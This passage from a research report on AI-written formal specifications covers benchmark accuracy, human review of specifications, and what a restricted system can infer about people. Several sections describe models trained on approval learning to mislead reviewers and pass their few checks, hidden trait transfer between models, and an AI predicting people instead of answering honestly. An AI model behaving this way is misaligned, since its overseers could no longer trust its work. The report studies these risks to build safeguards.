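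The filtered models knew much less of the targeted biology, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted learning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about it, more than ten times as much training as methods applied to finished models could withstand. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

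That last result was a weakness for O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted to prevent misuse, but it would be an advantage for a specification writer. A writer without a human model would still have to use the manager's answers and the authority's service standard. If the result carries over from biology, the writer could do so without having learned much about people beforehand, much as Garrabrant's separate channel would require.

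Filtering out knowledge of people would be far harder, though. Dangerous biology has its own vocabulary, so more than 90 percent of the documents passed the first check. But evidence of what people want appears in nearly everything they write, including recipes, product reviews and bug reports. A filter strict enough to remove it would leave little text from which to learn a language. The researchers could also test for the knowledge they wanted to remove with a ready-made set of multiple-choice biology questions. Developers would need a comparable but much broader test for knowledge of people.

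A narrower filter might be practical. O'Brien and colleagues expect their method to work in other domains, and developers could use it to remove texts on persuasion, negotiation and psychology, or on how engineers review designs. The model might still know what people usually mean by "passenger" but be worse at predicting what would impress a manager. Filtering might not separate these two kinds of knowledge cleanly, though, since a model would learn both from any large body of conversation.

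Training on data that people did not write would avoid the problem. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests training in a virtual environment generated by a program. This approach could suit a restricted system, but not a specification writer, whose input is human language.

Even if developers succeeded, a specification writer with no human model would be much less helpful. It could not tell that "nobody" means passengers and not drivers. Suppose it considered eight groups of people, ten ways of summarizing their waits and every whole-minute limit up to an hour. Choosing among these 4,800 specifications takes about 12.2 bits, so it would have to ask at least 13 yes-or-no questions instead of 5, and the manager would find many of them absurd. Worse, the writer would not notice what was missing from its list. It would not ask about full buses unless someone had put crowding on the list, and it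 would not recognize a timetable with no buses as a problem.

People can partly make up for a specification writer's lack of a human model. If planners have written a good form, or engineers a full standard, such a writer could translate a request into a specification. This would meet Kumar and Garrabrant's condition that only people, or systems that do not model people, turn tasks into specifications. For a request such as "do no harm", however, the people who wrote the form would have to do nearly all the translation themselves.

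## How accurate machine-written specifications are

Only the bus manager can say whether a specification of the timetable is right. A verifier can check a timetable against the specification, but it can't tell whether the specification matches what the manager wants, because only the manager knows that. Lahiri counts checking a specification against the user's intent among the most important open problems in intent formalization. Researchers who measure how accurately AI assistants write specifications therefore need a stand-in for the user, and the scores depend heavily on which stand-in they choose.

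### Scoring against tests

Lahiri's stand-in is a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with an output that the user accepts. A *sound specification* does not reject correct results, so it must accept every pair in the set. A *complete specification* rejects incorrect results. To measure completeness, a program makes small changes to the correct outputs, which researchers call mutations, and counts how many of the changed outputs the specification rejects:

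completeness = rejected mutated outputs / all mutated outputs

The measure is a fraction because a changed output is sometimes still acceptable, for example when the user doesn't care about order. Developers can apply both measures before anyone writes a program.

Lahiri gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. With a and b for the lists and r for the result, it has two conditions:

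- ∀x: x ∈ r → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)
- No element appears twice in r.

Expert reviewers had labeled this specification "strong". If the two lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. The specification accepts that result, so it is sound on this test. Of four incorrect results made by changing the correct one, it rejects [2, 3, 4], because 4 is not in the first list, and [2, 2, 3], because 2 appears twice. But it accepts [2] and the empty list, so its completeness on this test is 2/4.

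The error is in the arrow (→), which requires everything in the result to be a common element but doesn't require every common element to be in the result. An empty list therefore satisfies the condition. Replacing → with ↔ adds the missing requirement, and the specification then rejects all four wrong results. Automated scoring found this error, along with others that the human labelers had missed.

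The score is only as reliable as the tests. If the mutations had only added elements, the faulty specification would have scored 2/2. Lahiri says that mutations should resemble the mistakes people and AI systems actually make, and that a specification that passes a handful of tests may still reject correct results on other inputs.

### Results on short functions

Early results were modest. In 2024, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues asked language models to write postconditions, which are conditions that a function's output must meet. Lahiri reports that these postconditions caught about one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Daikon, an older tool that infers such conditions from program runs, had missed some of those bugs. The 20 network parsers from 3DGen show that language models could already do much better when they started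 from a precise written standard.

Newer benchmarks score specifications separately from code and proofs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3 percent of the tasks in one attempt, correct code for 72.6 percent, and a valid proof for 4.9 percent. (*VERINA* swaps Lahiri's meanings of "sound" and "complete", but the combined score requires both.) The researchers had first rewritten short or ambiguous task descriptions, so the score mostly measures translation of a fairly complete text. A manager's one-sentence request would leave more room for error.

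*CLEVER* (2025) uses a stricter stand-in for the user, a hidden specification written by a person. For each of 161 tasks from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the model must write a specification in Lean and then prove that it is equivalent to the hidden one. In the original tests, the best result was 3 out of 161.

A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with three AI agents that could run Lean and correct their own mistakes. It counted a specification as valid if it was a defensible reading of the description. Over two or three rounds, the agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 wrote valid specifications for 98.8, 93.2 and 87.0 percent of the tasks, respectively. They proved their specification equivalent to the hidden one for only 41.6, 37.3 and 28.6 percent, respectively.

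Most of the gap came from problems in the benchmark. The audit found that 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all 80 findings. In 13 more tasks, the description allowed a reading that differed from the reference. The high validity scores call for some caution because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid. The researchers checked the Claude agent's judgments and found them reliable.

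A valid specification may still not be the one the user had in mind. On the 80 tasks with sound references, the Claude agent wrote a valid specification for 77 in its first two rounds but matched the reference on only 61. The researchers then asked it to list all admissible readings of each unmatched task, up to four. This raised the number of matches only to 65.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a much lower figure on nearly the same problems in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They used all 164 HumanEval tasks and asked for specifications in Rocq, another proof system. Each task had about 756 correct examples and ten wrong ones. A specification passed if a language model could prove that the specification accepted every correct example and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28 percent, while GPT-5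 and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored about 15 percent.

The prover caused much of this failure. When Yang and colleagues gave it specifications that experts had written and reviewed, it could prove on only 30 percent of the tasks that the specification accepted all the correct examples. A successful proof shows that a specification accepts an example, but a failed proof may only mean that the prover was too weak. Invalid Rocq code also ruled out 22 percent of Gemini's specifications at the start. The agents in the Lean audit could compile and fix their drafts, and all their specifications compiled. The gap between 28 and 98.8 percent therefore reflects tools and scoring at least as much as how well the models understood the tasks.

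### Results on real software and robots

Scores fall when the functions come from real projects. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) uses 420 Python and Java functions from 121 open-source projects. It tests each set of postconditions against the original code and about two dozen versions with deliberate bugs. A set was correct if the original code never violated it, and complete if it was correct and every buggy version violated it. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct postconditions 63 percent of the time and complete ones 21 percent of the time. GPT-5 scored 48 and 26 percent.

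Two thirds of Claude's correct specifications let at least one bug through. Retrying helped, but even with five attempts, GPT-5 produced at least one complete set for only 45 percent of the functions and Claude for 29 percent. A short guide to the specification languages raised Claude's correctness to 81 percent but its completeness only to 28 percent. The models could learn the notation quickly, but they still left out conditions.

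Longer functions were harder to specify. When Claude saw only the code, its postconditions were complete for 39 percent of functions under 20 lines, 21 percent of those with 20 to 39 lines, and 8 percent of those with 40 lines or more. Functions that relied on other parts of a project were also harder to specify than standalone ones. The gap between correctness and completeness was largest when the models saw only the plain-language comments, which is the condition closest to a specification writer's position.

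The test closest to a task about people involves robots that work with them. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on descriptions of three settings: coffee delivery, transport guided by a user, and a factory. The model had to extract the requirements from each description, discard those the verification tool could not check, and translate the rest into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.

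Translation into formal queries was fairly accurate. Of 72 queries, 69 compiled and 56 (77.8 percent) were counted as having the right meaning. Only 25 of those matched the researchers' own queries exactly, and a language model judged the other 31 equivalent. The model accepted all 25 reworded queries in the factory setting but only 3 of 12 in the transport setting, so the 77.8 percent figure depends a good deal on how reliable the model's judgments are.

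The model did worse at extraction, missing 28 of the 71 requirements that the researchers had listed by hand. In the transport setting it missed 15 of 26, including limits set by the robot's battery and by human fatigue. A robot could satisfy every formula in the resulting specification and still exhaust the person it was supposed to help. When the model sorted the requirements, it kept 94 percent of the checkable ones. Tagliaferro and colleagues tested each step separately, with correct input. If errors at the three steps were independent, about 44 percent of the requirements would get through all three (0.606 × 0.942 × 0.778).

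The model also added plausible requirements that the descriptions did not contain, such as that a robot following someone keep a safe distance. The researchers counted these additions as errors, which is right for autoformalization, but they could raise a score for intent formalization.

### Kinds of error, and which ones a verifier detects

The "common elements" function can illustrate four kinds of error. In each case the verifier works perfectly and the specification is at fault.

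| Error | Fault in the specification | Verdict that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | It does not require all the common elements | For 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the verifier accepts 2 alone |
| Vacuous | Its conditions apply only to elements that are in the result | The verifier accepts an empty list for any input |
| Too strong | It requires ascending order, which the user did not ask for | The verifier rejects 3, 2 |
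| Different wish | It keeps repeated elements, but the user wanted each one once | For 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, the verifier accepts 2, 2 and rejects 2 |

On real software, the main problem was that postconditions were too weak. Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 cases in which correct postconditions had missed a bug. In 78 percent, the postconditions constrained the function's return value too loosely, even though it was often a simple value such as a number. Of 50 incorrect sets of postconditions they inspected, 54 percent misused the specification language, and 34 percent were too strong because they required behavior that neither the code nor the documentation supported.

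A verifier cannot detect on its own that a specification is too weak. In their audit, Sosso and colleagues found 81 tasks in which the reference specification, or a definition it relied on, was flawed. The Claude agent wrote programs for 34 of these tasks and proved them correct against the flawed specification. It did so for 13 of the 17 tasks whose flaw weakened the specification, but for only 21 of the other 64. A weak specification is easier to satisfy, so a successful proof is least informative where the specification leaves out the most.

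An overly strong specification is sometimes easy to detect. If the bus specification requires a departure every two minutes from every stop, the restricted system will prove that 40 buses are not enough, and the manager will look for the reason. But if an invented rule excludes only some good timetables, the restricted system will return another timetable, and the manager will not notice the rule or see the better timetables it excluded.

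Software can detect many vacuous specifications if someone thinks to test for them. It can submit an empty list, or a timetable with no buses, and check whether the verifier accepts it. A related fault, specifications that no program can satisfy, can distort scoring. *CLEVER* treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both. A specification that requires a result to be both longer and shorter than the input therefore counts as equivalent to one that requires it to be both even and odd, because no program satisfies either. Sosso and colleagues found two equivalence proofs that were empty in this way. They suggest requiring an example program that provably satisfies each specification.

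No internal check can detect that a specification clearly states something other than what the user wants. Such a specification is consistent, some results satisfy it and others do not, and a proof about it is valid. Only information from the user can reveal the error, such as a test where the specification and the user's intent require different results. Formal mathematics has the same problem, because a prover can establish a theorem without anyone knowing whether the formal statement matches the original. In *claimcheck*, Amster (2026) assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts, including theorem statements, to measure how well automatic checkers detect such mismatches.

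A specification writer can also copy errors from a proposed solution. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements? (2026)* tested models that were given a requirement and code that might be wrong. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that were weak or that described what the code did, so the faulty code passed verification. Better prompts did not fully solve this. The arrangement in this report avoids this problem as long as the specification writer finishes before the restricted system produces anything. The problem returns if people send a rejected timetable back to the specification writer and ask it to revise the specification.

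### Specifications that people write

Human-written specifications are a less reliable standard than the benchmarks suggest. Half of the reference specifications in the Lean audit were arguably wrong, although people had written them to judge models. Many of the errors were hard to find by automated testing, which had flagged only 18 of the 161 tasks as defective in an earlier study.

People and models made different mistakes. In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the writer had expressed an idea incorrectly in Lean. In 15 tasks, the writer had joined two conditions with "and" where the second should have applied only if the first was true. For example, a specification for a function that returns the largest number in a list should require that if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number. If it instead requires that the list is not empty and the result is its largest number, no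 result is acceptable for an empty list. In most of the other faulty references, the writer had misread the description.

The Claude agent rarely made errors of expression. Its faulty specifications mostly lacked a condition that the description required. It found faults in 10 of its own specifications in the first round and in 2 after the researchers gave it guidelines and test cases. These counts do not show that it is more accurate than a careful person, because it judged its own work and had tools for correcting it. In the Rocq experiment, replacing the models' specifications with ones that experts had written and reviewed raised the share that passed by an average of 5 percentage points. The experts needed several person-weeks to write the full set.

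Software that checks for common mistakes in a formal language can catch a misplaced "and", but someone has to think of a missing condition, because the omission leaves nothing in the text for the software to detect.

### From short functions to bus passengers

The best results come from short, self-contained, well-known problems, whose descriptions include most of what matters and whose correct outputs are easy to compute. Few requests about people have these features. In Zhang and Zhai's study, completeness was about four fifths lower for the longest functions than for the shortest, even though both had developers' tests that defined what was correct.

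Even if each specification is likely to be valid, a large system may still contain some that are not. In a single round with guidelines, the Claude agent wrote valid specifications for 97.5 percent of the tasks. If a system needed 100 specifications, each with that chance of being valid independently of the others, the chance that all of them were valid would be about 8 percent. In practice, errors are probably not independent, since a model that leaves out crowding at one bus stop is likely to leave it out at the others. The chance of an entirely valid set is therefore probably higher than 8 percent, but the errors will tend to come in groups.

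Benchmarks also test specifications against ordinary mistakes, whereas a restricted system searches for whatever the specification permits. Completeness measured on a sample is therefore weak evidence of what that search will find. Suppose a specification rejects 99 out of 100 faulty timetables, so its completeness is 99 percent. If the one it accepts neglects the edge of town, a system searching for the timetable with the fewest buses may well find it.

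For tasks about people, it is also unclear who should supply the tests. A mutation can include full buses at the stadium only if someone has thought of them. If the same language model writes both the specification and the faulty timetables, it may overlook crowding in both, and the specification will get a perfect score. In the robot study, the researchers chose the requirements without asking the people who would work beside the robots, so the missing limit on fatigue counted as an error only because the researchers had thought of it.

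## Checking that a specification says what was meant

The bus manager has to approve the specification before the restricted system can start. The verifier cannot catch errors in the specification that the manager misses, because it checks timetables only against the specification.

*Thoughts on Human Models* argues for independent audits of an AI's designs, and the argument applies to specifications too. An assistant's model of humans helps it work out what people want in a specification. The same model may also help it predict what reviewers will accept, especially if its developers trained it on reviewers' approval. It could learn which conditions reviewers look for, how much of a long text they read, and which explanations reassure them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. The student's scores rise but become a worse measure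 of how well the student knows the subject.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10 percent of a writer's drafts are good, and the manager approves 90 percent of the good drafts and 5 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the manager approves 90 good ones and 45 bad ones, so 67 percent of approved drafts are good. If the writer's skill at pleasing reviewers raises the approval rate for bad drafts to 30 percent, the manager approves 270 bad drafts, and only 25 percent of approved drafts are good. The manager would see only that approvals rose from 135 to 360, which looks like progress.

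Approval multiplies the odds that a draft is good by the ratio of the two pass rates. The odds start at 1 to 9. A ratio of 18 (0.90/0.05) raises them to 2 to 1, while a ratio of 3 (0.90/0.30) raises them only to 1 to 3. Training on approval may also improve the drafts, which could compensate for the lower ratio. In this example, the share of good drafts would have to rise from 10 to 40 percent for an approved draft to be as likely to be good as it was before.

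Rejecting drafts and asking for new ones can make approval weaker evidence that a draft is good, even if the writer learns nothing about its reviewers. In the earlier case, bad drafts pass 5 percent of the time. If the writer resubmits each rejected draft up to four times, rewording it without fixing any mistakes, and the reviews are independent, a bad draft eventually passes 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵) and a good one almost always does. An approved draft is then good with probability 0.33. Real revisions also correct mistakes, so the true effect would be smaller.

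### How well people read formal specifications

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how well people understand linear temporal logic, a widely used version of temporal logic. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning that introduced the logic with a mistake, which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team then asked students who had taken a course on the subject, and researchers who had used the logic before, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

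| Group | Errors in reading formulas | Errors in writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

People made roughly half as many errors reading formulas as writing them, which is a reason to let a language model write and people review. But these were single short formulas. Someone with an independent 15 percent chance of misreading each one would read all the formulas in a set of ten correctly only about 20 percent of the time.

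Some of the errors would matter for buses. In this logic, "the bus waits until the train arrives" also requires that the train arrive at some point. Half of the first group of students, and most of the second, thought such a rule could hold even if the second event never happened. A manager with the same misconception would not realize that no timetable can satisfy the rule on a day when the train is canceled. A formula such as "if someone is at the stop, a bus comes within ten minutes" applies only to the first moment of the day unless "always" precedes it. People also often left out "always" when writing formulas, and some assumed it was there when reading formulas that lacked it.

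Reviewing a specification is harder than translating it, because the reviewer has to consider every result it allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 people could do this in *STL*, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw a starting position and a specification for the blue team's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Winning the game stood in for what a user wants, so every question had a correct answer.

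On average, people answered 45 percent of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so a reviewer who approved everything would have scored about 50 percent. The participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that some people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

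Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make reviewers think harder in *STL*, a follow-up with 55 people and a similar game. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Some had to construct three winning plans that met the specification before approving it, or one losing plan before rejecting it. They spent about twice as long as the control group, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. They scored 66 percent, or 67 percent if software told them when a plan broke the specification, compared with 62 percent for the control group.

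One reason may be that finding three good plans is weak evidence that the others are good. Participants who wrongly approved a faulty specification were more likely than those who rejected it to have constructed plans that satisfied it. Unlike the earlier study, this one found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications. One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, which is a more promising way to read a specification that a powerful search will use.

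Both studies used an unfamiliar game, and most participants had no training in formal logic. A transport manager reviewing a timetable would know the subject much better and have more at stake. But the specifications were short, and nobody had trained a model to make them convincing.

### Models trained on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what such training can do. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, though developers usually replace the people with an automatic system that imitates their ratings. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

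Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers to questions that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one stand-in and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. Even before the training, reviewers accepted wrong programs about as often as the manager accepts bad drafts in the worse half of the invented example.

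The programming experiment is the closer parallel to writing specifications. A pilot study had shown that reviewers usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in a larger set. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that reviewers wrote, which the model had never seen. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made reviewers rely more on their tests. A specification writer rewarded in the same way might learn to satisfy the few checks that managers usually make and leave mistakes elsewhere.

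The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, the reviewers worked under time pressure, and the experiment covered answers and programs, not specifications. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether the output was correct, rather than on reviewers' approval, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. Developers could therefore keep reviewers' approval out of a specification writer's training wherever they have another standard, such as a thorough set of tests. For a request like the bus manager's, there may be no such standard, and the remaining options are ways to make the user's judgment depend less on the writer.

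### Asking about concrete cases

The manager could judge sample timetables instead of formulas. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that does something similar for programs. A language model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It then shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly. The user says whether the test's output is right, and TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. If a candidates pass a test and b fail it, the test's score is:

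score = min(a, b) / max(a, b)

The same method could choose among draft specifications. Suppose there are ten drafts, and the test is a timetable that leaves people at the stadium because the buses are full. If five drafts accept it and five reject it, the test scores 1, so the manager will see it early. If nine accept it, the score is 1/9. If all ten accept it, the score is 0, and the manager will probably never see it.

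Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder with 15 programmers, nine of them from academia, on three short Python tasks. Each task had five candidate programs, one of which was correct. Programmers who had only the candidates gave the right answer 40 percent of the time. Those who first approved or rejected two tests did so 84 percent of the time. When programmers instead supplied the expected outputs themselves, the figure was 64 percent, which was not a statistically significant improvement over having only the candidates.

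The 84 percent figure comes from favorable conditions. The researchers chose tests that each exposed one or two of the wrong candidates, and they made sure the correct program was among the five. In ordinary use, all the candidates may be wrong in the same way.

Concrete cases help with independence because the manager judges an outcome, not the writer's account of it. The manager doesn't need to know what "until" means in logic to object to a bus that leaves people behind. But a language model still proposes the cases and their expected answers, and those answers can influence the user. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number, counting up from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but when others had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that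 people might not have noticed the mistake if the test had proposed 3.

In another task, however, both tests proposed wrong outputs, and everyone who had to approve or reject them rejected them, so people were not simply agreeing with whatever they saw. The danger is a writer that can predict which wrong answers people will miss. The manager could avoid some of the writer's influence by judging each timetable before learning what the draft requires, though the third version of TiCoder suggests that this would cause more mistakes. A single mistaken judgment removes every correct candidate, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about.

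### A formal language close to English

Another approach is to make the specification easier to read. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Astrogator for Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure computers. The user confirms a query in a formal language designed to resemble English and use the same concepts as the original request. A verifier then checks the generated program against the query.

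This spares the user technical details that have little to do with the request. For example, the correct way to install a Python package depends on the operating system, and language models often get it wrong. A user who cannot spot that mistake in the program can still confirm that they want the package installed.

On 21 tasks, Astrogator proved 83 percent of correct programs correct and identified 92 percent of incorrect ones. These figures measure how well the verifier compares programs with the query, not how often users notice that a query is wrong. Councilman and colleagues expect every program the user would accept to satisfy the query, but often other programs will satisfy it too. For example, if a user asks for a file at a certain location without mentioning its owner, a program may satisfy the query and still make the wrong person its owner.

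For buses, the designers of such a language might define a few dozen phrases, such as "longest wait" and "everyone who comes to a stop". They would write the definitions before any specification was drafted, and other experts could take their time reviewing them. The specification writer could only choose and combine the phrases. This would limit how much it could influence the manager, because it couldn't hide an omission in a long formula or add a reassuring argument.

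Familiar words can also mislead. If the language defines "passenger" as someone who boards a bus, a manager who reads the word in its ordinary sense will assume that it includes people who give up waiting. Hurley and colleagues left English translations out of their experiment because earlier research had found that people who read specifications in ordinary language tend to replace logical reasoning with the shortcuts they use in everyday speech. A manager therefore needs to see what each phrase includes and excludes, ideally with examples.

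### Translating the specification back into words

The writer could also use a conventional formal language and have software translate the result back into English for the manager to compare with the original request. This works well for a complete request, but less well for an incomplete one such as "nobody waits too long".

Suppose a user asks that passengers not wait too long, and a language model writes a formula that limits the average wait to 10 minutes. If the same model translates the formula back into English while it can still see the request, it may write "passengers do not wait too long". This matches the request but hides the choice to limit the average wait. An accurate translation of the formula should be more specific than a vague request, so a near-perfect match is a reason to check the formula again.

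A second translator that sees only the formula would be less likely to repeat the request. Because formal languages have fixed grammars, this translator could be a program with hand-written templates instead of a language model. It might produce, "Add up the waits of everyone who boards a bus and divide by the number of those people. The result is at most 10 minutes." Such a program has no human model and can't adjust its wording to please the manager, so its translation is independent of the formula's writer.

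The manager still has to notice what is wrong with it. Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as English text, with words in place of every symbol and each condition on its own line. Participants preferred this version but were no more accurate with it than with formulas. The text above mentions "everyone who boards a bus", but doesn't state that this leaves out people who never board.

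Software can also compare more than two texts, for example by checking whether the request, the specification, its translation and a set of sample timetables all agree. If any two conflict, at least one contains a mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence, because everything the writer derived from a misreading will share it. If the writer took "nobody waits too long" to be about averages, its sample timetables may be about averages too. The check is more informative if one of the items comes from another source, such as a list of past passenger complaints.

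### Comparing several writers

Different language models could write specifications from the same request without seeing one another's drafts. Software would then look for timetables that some drafts accept and others reject, and ask the manager about those. This uses the manager's time efficiently, and it works even if no model can detect its own mistakes. It also means the manager decides which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is. Siu and colleagues recommend asking people the question this way because it may counteract the tendency to approve.

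This comparison can miss errors because models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Five models asked to "remove duplicates" might all keep one copy of each number. If the user wanted every repeated number removed entirely, all five answers would be wrong in the same way, and comparing them would reveal no difference to ask the user about.

Suppose each of three AI writers omits crowding from 20 percent of its drafts. If their mistakes were independent, all three would omit it only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). But if some feature of the wording leads every writer to omit it in 15 percent of requests, and the remaining mistakes are independent, all three will omit it about 15 percent of the time, even though each writer's overall rate is still 20 percent. Adding more writers would hardly reduce that figure. The manager might even be more confident in the faulty specification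 because all three drafts agreed.

Training on approval could make this worse. Reviewers penalize the mistakes they notice, so training tends to remove those and leave the ones they overlook. Wen and colleagues found that their trained programming model made fewer of the common errors that people check for. If several developers train their models on similar reviewers' judgments, the models will tend to have the same remaining mistakes, and the bus manager may well overlook them too.

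Comparing writers is therefore more useful when their training or experience differs. One might have learned from correct answers instead of approval, and another might be an experienced planner who writes a short list of conditions without seeing any draft. The planner also has blind spots, but they may differ from those of the other writers.

### Searching for absurd results

In the last approach, software searches for the strangest results that still satisfy a draft specification. One such result is the empty list, which satisfies the "common elements" specification that Lahiri describes. This approach does not depend on disagreement between writers.

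A simple version for buses would look for timetables that meet the specification but make some quantity in the model of the city, such as the longest wait or the number of people left behind, as large or as small as possible. If the specification limits only the average wait of 100 passengers to 10 minutes, the search might return a timetable under which 99 of them wait 4 minutes and the last waits just over ten hours. The manager's reason for rejecting that timetable shows which condition is missing.

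Hurley and colleagues suggest something similar to help reviewers. Signal temporal logic, the language in their experiment, can measure how close a result comes to breaking a specification. If the limit is 10 minutes and the longest wait is 9, the margin is 1 minute. Software could show reviewers a varied set of results with very small margins. This is useful for checking whether a limit is in the right place, but less useful for finding a missing condition. If the specification has no condition on crowding, a timetable with full buses may satisfy every condition by a wide margin. To find that timetable, the search has to vary quantities that the specification leaves out.

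Such a search can be independent of both the writer and the reviewer. Unlike davidad's elicitors, which predict what the manager will notice or dislike, it chooses cases by their numbers. The restricted system could run the search itself, since it is good at finding results and has no information about what impresses managers. Its builders would have it produce extreme timetables for inspection before asking it for one to use.

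However, a search without a human model cannot identify which extremes matter. It might return hundreds of odd timetables, most of them harmless, and the manager would have time to review only a few. If a language model sorted them, it would choose what the manager sees, and the problem of independence would return. A fixed rule, such as showing the largest and smallest value of each quantity, avoids this but wastes some of the manager's attention.

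The search also covers only what the model of the city includes. If the model omits bus capacity, the search cannot find a timetable under which full buses leave passengers behind. Someone has to add that information first, and a planner who has seen the stadium after a match is more likely to identify the omission than software that has only the draft.

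## What the restricted system can learn about people from its specification

The restricted system never sees the manager's sentence, but it does receive some information about people through the specification, which a system with a human model wrote. How much it receives depends on what the specification contains, whether a neural network forms part of it, and what happens when reviewers reject a result.

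### Traces of people in a formula

Suppose the specification caps every wait at 10 minutes and asks the restricted system to minimize

cost = total minutes of waiting + 0.5 × total minutes of standing on the bus

From this specification, a system could infer that bus riders dislike waiting, mind standing half as much, and can tolerate 10 minutes at a stop. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded in *Thoughts on Human Models* that even tasks that look neutral contain some information about people. Their example is a puzzle, which reveals more about its designer if the designer adapted it from a problem that matters to people.

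The specification may give the restricted system little information about people. If the specification writer picks from a fixed list of 1,000 specifications, its choice carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. That limit applies only if the list existed beforehand. A freely written specification of 1,000 characters, at 7 bits per character, could carry up to 7,000 bits, though most of that information would probably be about roads and buses rather than people.

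A single specification mainly reveals what the manager asked for. A system that compares many specifications could also learn what the manager overlooks, which would be more dangerous. For example, if 90 of 100 earlier transport specifications limited crowding and the current one does not, the system could infer that this manager probably forgot about crowding.

Language models can make inferences of this kind. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained one only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it. Presumably it had learned about Paris in its original training and could connect the distances to that knowledge. A restricted system with no such background would be less able to make such inferences, but deleting explicit statements about people would not guarantee that it knew nothing about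 them.

Text from a language model may also contain traces that no reader would notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a "teacher" model told to love cats could pass that preference to a "student" model through lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reported that this transfer is fragile. In one experiment, about 9 percent of a model's answers mentioned wolves before it trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. After training, 50 percent did when the test opened with the same standing instruction as the training, and 13 percent did when it opened with none. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on.

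This matters mainly if developers train the restricted system on thousands of machine-written specifications, since reading one specification does not change a system's weights. Also, the traits that passed between models were preferences rather than knowledge of people. But earlier work found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning procedure is not public, so training all the weights may not prevent it in every model.

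### Christiano's doubts about hiding information

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered whether keeping an AI ignorant of people could make it more honest. An AI trained to answer questions can score well by answering honestly or by predicting what a person would say, which he calls the "instrumental policy". An AI that could not predict people might have to answer honestly.

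An AI can arrive at the instrumental policy by reusing a human model it already has. Christiano writes that an AI that knew nothing about people couldn't do this, but he thinks some information about them will inevitably leak, because the things people make reveal how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The AI might then learn something between honest answering and prediction. He thinks moderate leakage might be fine, but he would be uncomfortable relying on that.

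The AI could also learn to translate its own picture of the world into the human one, and then report what a person would believe. Hiding facts does not prevent this, because people must show the AI questions with answers to train it at all, and those already contain enough information to work out how people see the world.

Christiano objects to such plans in general as "security through obscurity". Safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that becomes steadily more capable. He prefers methods that work even if the AI has a good model of humans, and would return to hiding information only if other approaches proved to be dead ends.

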